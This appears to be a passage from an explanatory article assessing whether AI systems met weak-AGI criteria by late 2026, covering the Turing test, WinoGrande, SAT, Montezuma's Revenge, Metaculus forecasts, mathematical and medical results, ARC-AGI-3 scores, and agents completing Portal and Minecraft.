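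The best-known result on conversation is from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had been told to adopt a persona, they chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, also relies on earlier GPT models for the Turing test. An expert with more than five minutes might still expose a model. The Loebner Prize stopped around 2020, so it no longer has judges to award its medal.

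A typical Winograd question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. On WinoGrande, a large collection of such questions, people score about 94% and guessing gives 50%. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and two months later Google reported 90.9% for PaLM 2, which is just above the pass mark. Developers have since moved on to harder tests.

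GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT math section, around the 89th percentile. Current models are far beyond that level. AGI Society cites OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The condition on training data is harder to meet. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to check.

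### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of traps. They have to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, and they lose a life after one mistake. A program that learns by trial and error therefore gets almost no feedback at first.

Specialised programs have explored the whole first level, but they needed far too much practice. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is

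100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames

The best-known of these programs, Go-Explore, used on the order of a billion frames. It could return to saved positions in the game, which a person with a joystick cannot do. It could not hold a conversation, so it would have failed the other tests.

The published results for general models are much worse. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games in which points are rare. The model scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for people. It correctly identified fetching the key as a goal but could not carry out the moves.

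Newer models play Atari games better than that, but tests of them have been short. *AtariBench* (2026) gave each model ten 30-second runs on each of 20 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked best on average, and random play was consistently near the bottom. Thirty seconds is too short to show whether a model could explore 24 rooms. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026.

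Those models have finished much longer games under easier conditions. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast had Astra play through all of Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The game was paused while the model thought, and the actual play lasted only about two hours. The Metaculus test might allow pausing, since its limit is on the amount of play. But Astra received the player's position as well as screenshots, and the test allows only images.

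Four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon had even more help when they completed Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that software gave them the positions of blocks and creatures as text, and that they never saw the screen.

Both runs suggest that planning a long game is no longer the main obstacle. A current model may well be able to explore all 24 rooms in time, but neither run shows that it can do so from the picture alone.

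### How the forecast moved in 2026

Forecasters on Metaculus have changed their minds several times about when one system will pass all four tests. The table also shows their forecasts for a harder question about general AI, whose tests include assembling a model car.

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
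| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

These dates are medians. Between October and June, the date for weakly general AI moved later about as fast as time passed, so it stayed two years away. It then moved almost ten months earlier. Metaculus's latest forecast ranges from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, with a quarter of the probability before that range and a quarter after it. The June range ended in March 2032, so forecasters now think a long wait is much less likely.

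Over the same period, forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier by more than two years, so they seem to have changed their view of AI progress as a whole, not just of one Atari game.

An earlier median date has already passed. Mantic's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a page for a betting market on a similar question, records that the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025 when the market opened. One person who bet against weak AGI arriving by the end of 2025 cited Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

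By early 2026, the other tests were no longer the main obstacle. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote in February that models had already met several of the criteria.

The question can stay open for years after that because a single system has to pass every test. Exceeding the SAT requirement, even by solving research problems in mathematics, does not make up for failing the game. The question also requires a public demonstration, and developers have little commercial reason to spend 100 hours on an old Atari game under these conditions or to train a model without SAT exams. The forecast therefore depends partly on when someone runs the tests and how strictly Metaculus applies the rules.

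The requirement for a single system is probably easier to meet than it was in 2020, since one model can now read images, answer questions about them, solve mathematics problems and control a game. But people still tend to credit one model with what several have done, and AGI Society points out that an ability shown across several systems does not necessarily belong to any one of them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and the company used Astra to formalise and verify it.

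### What AI systems do in late 2026

If weak AI means AI that can do useful intellectual work, the Atari game is not a requirement. Some of the clearest examples of such work are in mathematics, because computers can check the proofs.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. The model was given about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had not solved, mostly with a single prompt each, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

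In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of that space into itself. The model constructed a counterexample, so the answer is no. The proof is five pages long, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

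Medicine provides evidence from more ordinary work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study does not show that the system could replace a doctor, because simulated cases leave out examining and reassuring a patient, but weak AI only requires useful intellectual work, such as diagnosis.

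AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of AI's time horizon on software tasks in 2026 already looked too low by early March.

Teams of agents can take on larger projects. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, drivers and installer. Although copying a known kind of program is easier than inventing a new one, and a prototype may be unreliable in daily use, few people could have written this one in eight days.

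AI has also become very good at forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The best of these systems use extra tricks, such as having models from different companies investigate and debate a question. A combination like that might not count as a unified system on Metaculus, but it easily counts as weak AI in the broader sense.

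Any one of these results would establish weak AI in that sense, and together they show considerable breadth. They are weaker evidence of AGI, which requires competence at tasks nobody chose for a demonstration.

### Unfamiliar environments

Some people in the industry think AGI has arrived too. After the release of Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Both men lead companies that profit when people believe AGI has arrived.

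ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, was meant to expose what people overlook when they make such claims. A system plays a series of simple, turn-based games without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve all the games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. Soon after the test's release in March 2026, Chollet said that even top models scored below 1% (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). By 24 July the record was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

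The two scores differ because of how much the model could remember. In ARC Prize's standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The setup that produced the higher score, built for OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. People playing the games remember their earlier thoughts too, so this setup is arguably fairer for comparing the model with people. The standard setup is fairer for comparing developers because it treats all their models alike.

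Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Chollet's objection was about efficient learning, so a model that won only after thousands of attempts would not have answered it. Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning moves. In the standard setup, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer moves.

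Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December, again with the special arrangement. The winning entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, where programs must run offline, scored 72.56%.

Performance on unfamiliar games is therefore no longer good evidence that current models lack general intelligence, but it does not prove that they have reached AGI. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, warned against treating a perfect score as proof. The games are small and turn-based, and each has a definite solution. The early scores below 1% were not evidence against weak AI either, because a program can be very good at translating contracts without being able to learn an unexplained game.

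### Learning from experience

Sutton's objection that language models do not learn from what happens to them has held up better. A person who learns a skill at work still has it the next day. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so an agent can keep what it learns only by saving it, usually in notes or programs.

In the Minecraft run, the four agents wrote 2,783 short programs and saved 42 useful functions to reuse in later ones. When a creature's fireball destroyed items they had dropped, they worked out the cause and wrote a rule to prevent a repeat. They divided up the work without being told how, and no human intervened.

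The agents also died 605 times on the easy setting. The final boss, a dragon, took about half of the 27 hours and killed them 69 times. Crystals on tall towers kept healing it until one agent tried climbing up on piles of dirt, which players' guides have recommended for years. The agents learned from experience, but much less efficiently than Astra learned the small games in ARC-AGI-3.

Older models show a similar weakness on building tasks. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes tests on BuilderBench, where agents must work out how to build structures from blocks. Agents based on some of the strongest models of March 2026 got some blocks into place but usually did not discover the skills needed to finish the hard tasks. The researchers suspect that the agents try too few things with the blocks and consider too few ideas. The best models of that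 month also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so newer ones might do much better on BuilderBench as well.

An assistant that starts each job with only its training and a file of notes can still do the job, so none of this counts against weak AI. The weakness matters for AGI because people learn many occupations mostly by practising them. An agent that cannot build up skill over months would fall short of an experienced worker, however good its first attempt was.

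### Open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Developers can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, so they can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the successes. They can't score a business strategy or a piece of original research as easily.

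Current scores partly fit this view. Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest FrontierMath problems but scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that many office workers would find much easier than research mathematics. The top scorer on AutomationBench, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, reached 53.9%, and Fable 5.2 reached 51.4%.

But AutomationBench has a score, so its answers can be checked too. It may be hard because its tasks take many steps across several programs, not because their goals are unclear. Truly open-ended work is hard to measure for the same reason that it is hard to train on, so both sides have little evidence except examples. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports that Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business and do original academic research, among other things. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI or "jagged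 AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven. This is one expert's overall impression, not a score for either task, so it is weak evidence of how well the model does open-ended work.

Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a broader test of ten very different tasks. They would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system is general. Like the Metaculus question, the test measures breadth rather than excellence at a single task, but its tasks are far more demanding.

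Physical work matters only under definitions of AGI that include it. Models are also improving quickly at it, from a low level. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor and 29.8% for Astra. Fable 5.2 also outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots, although a simulated robot is easier to control than a real one.
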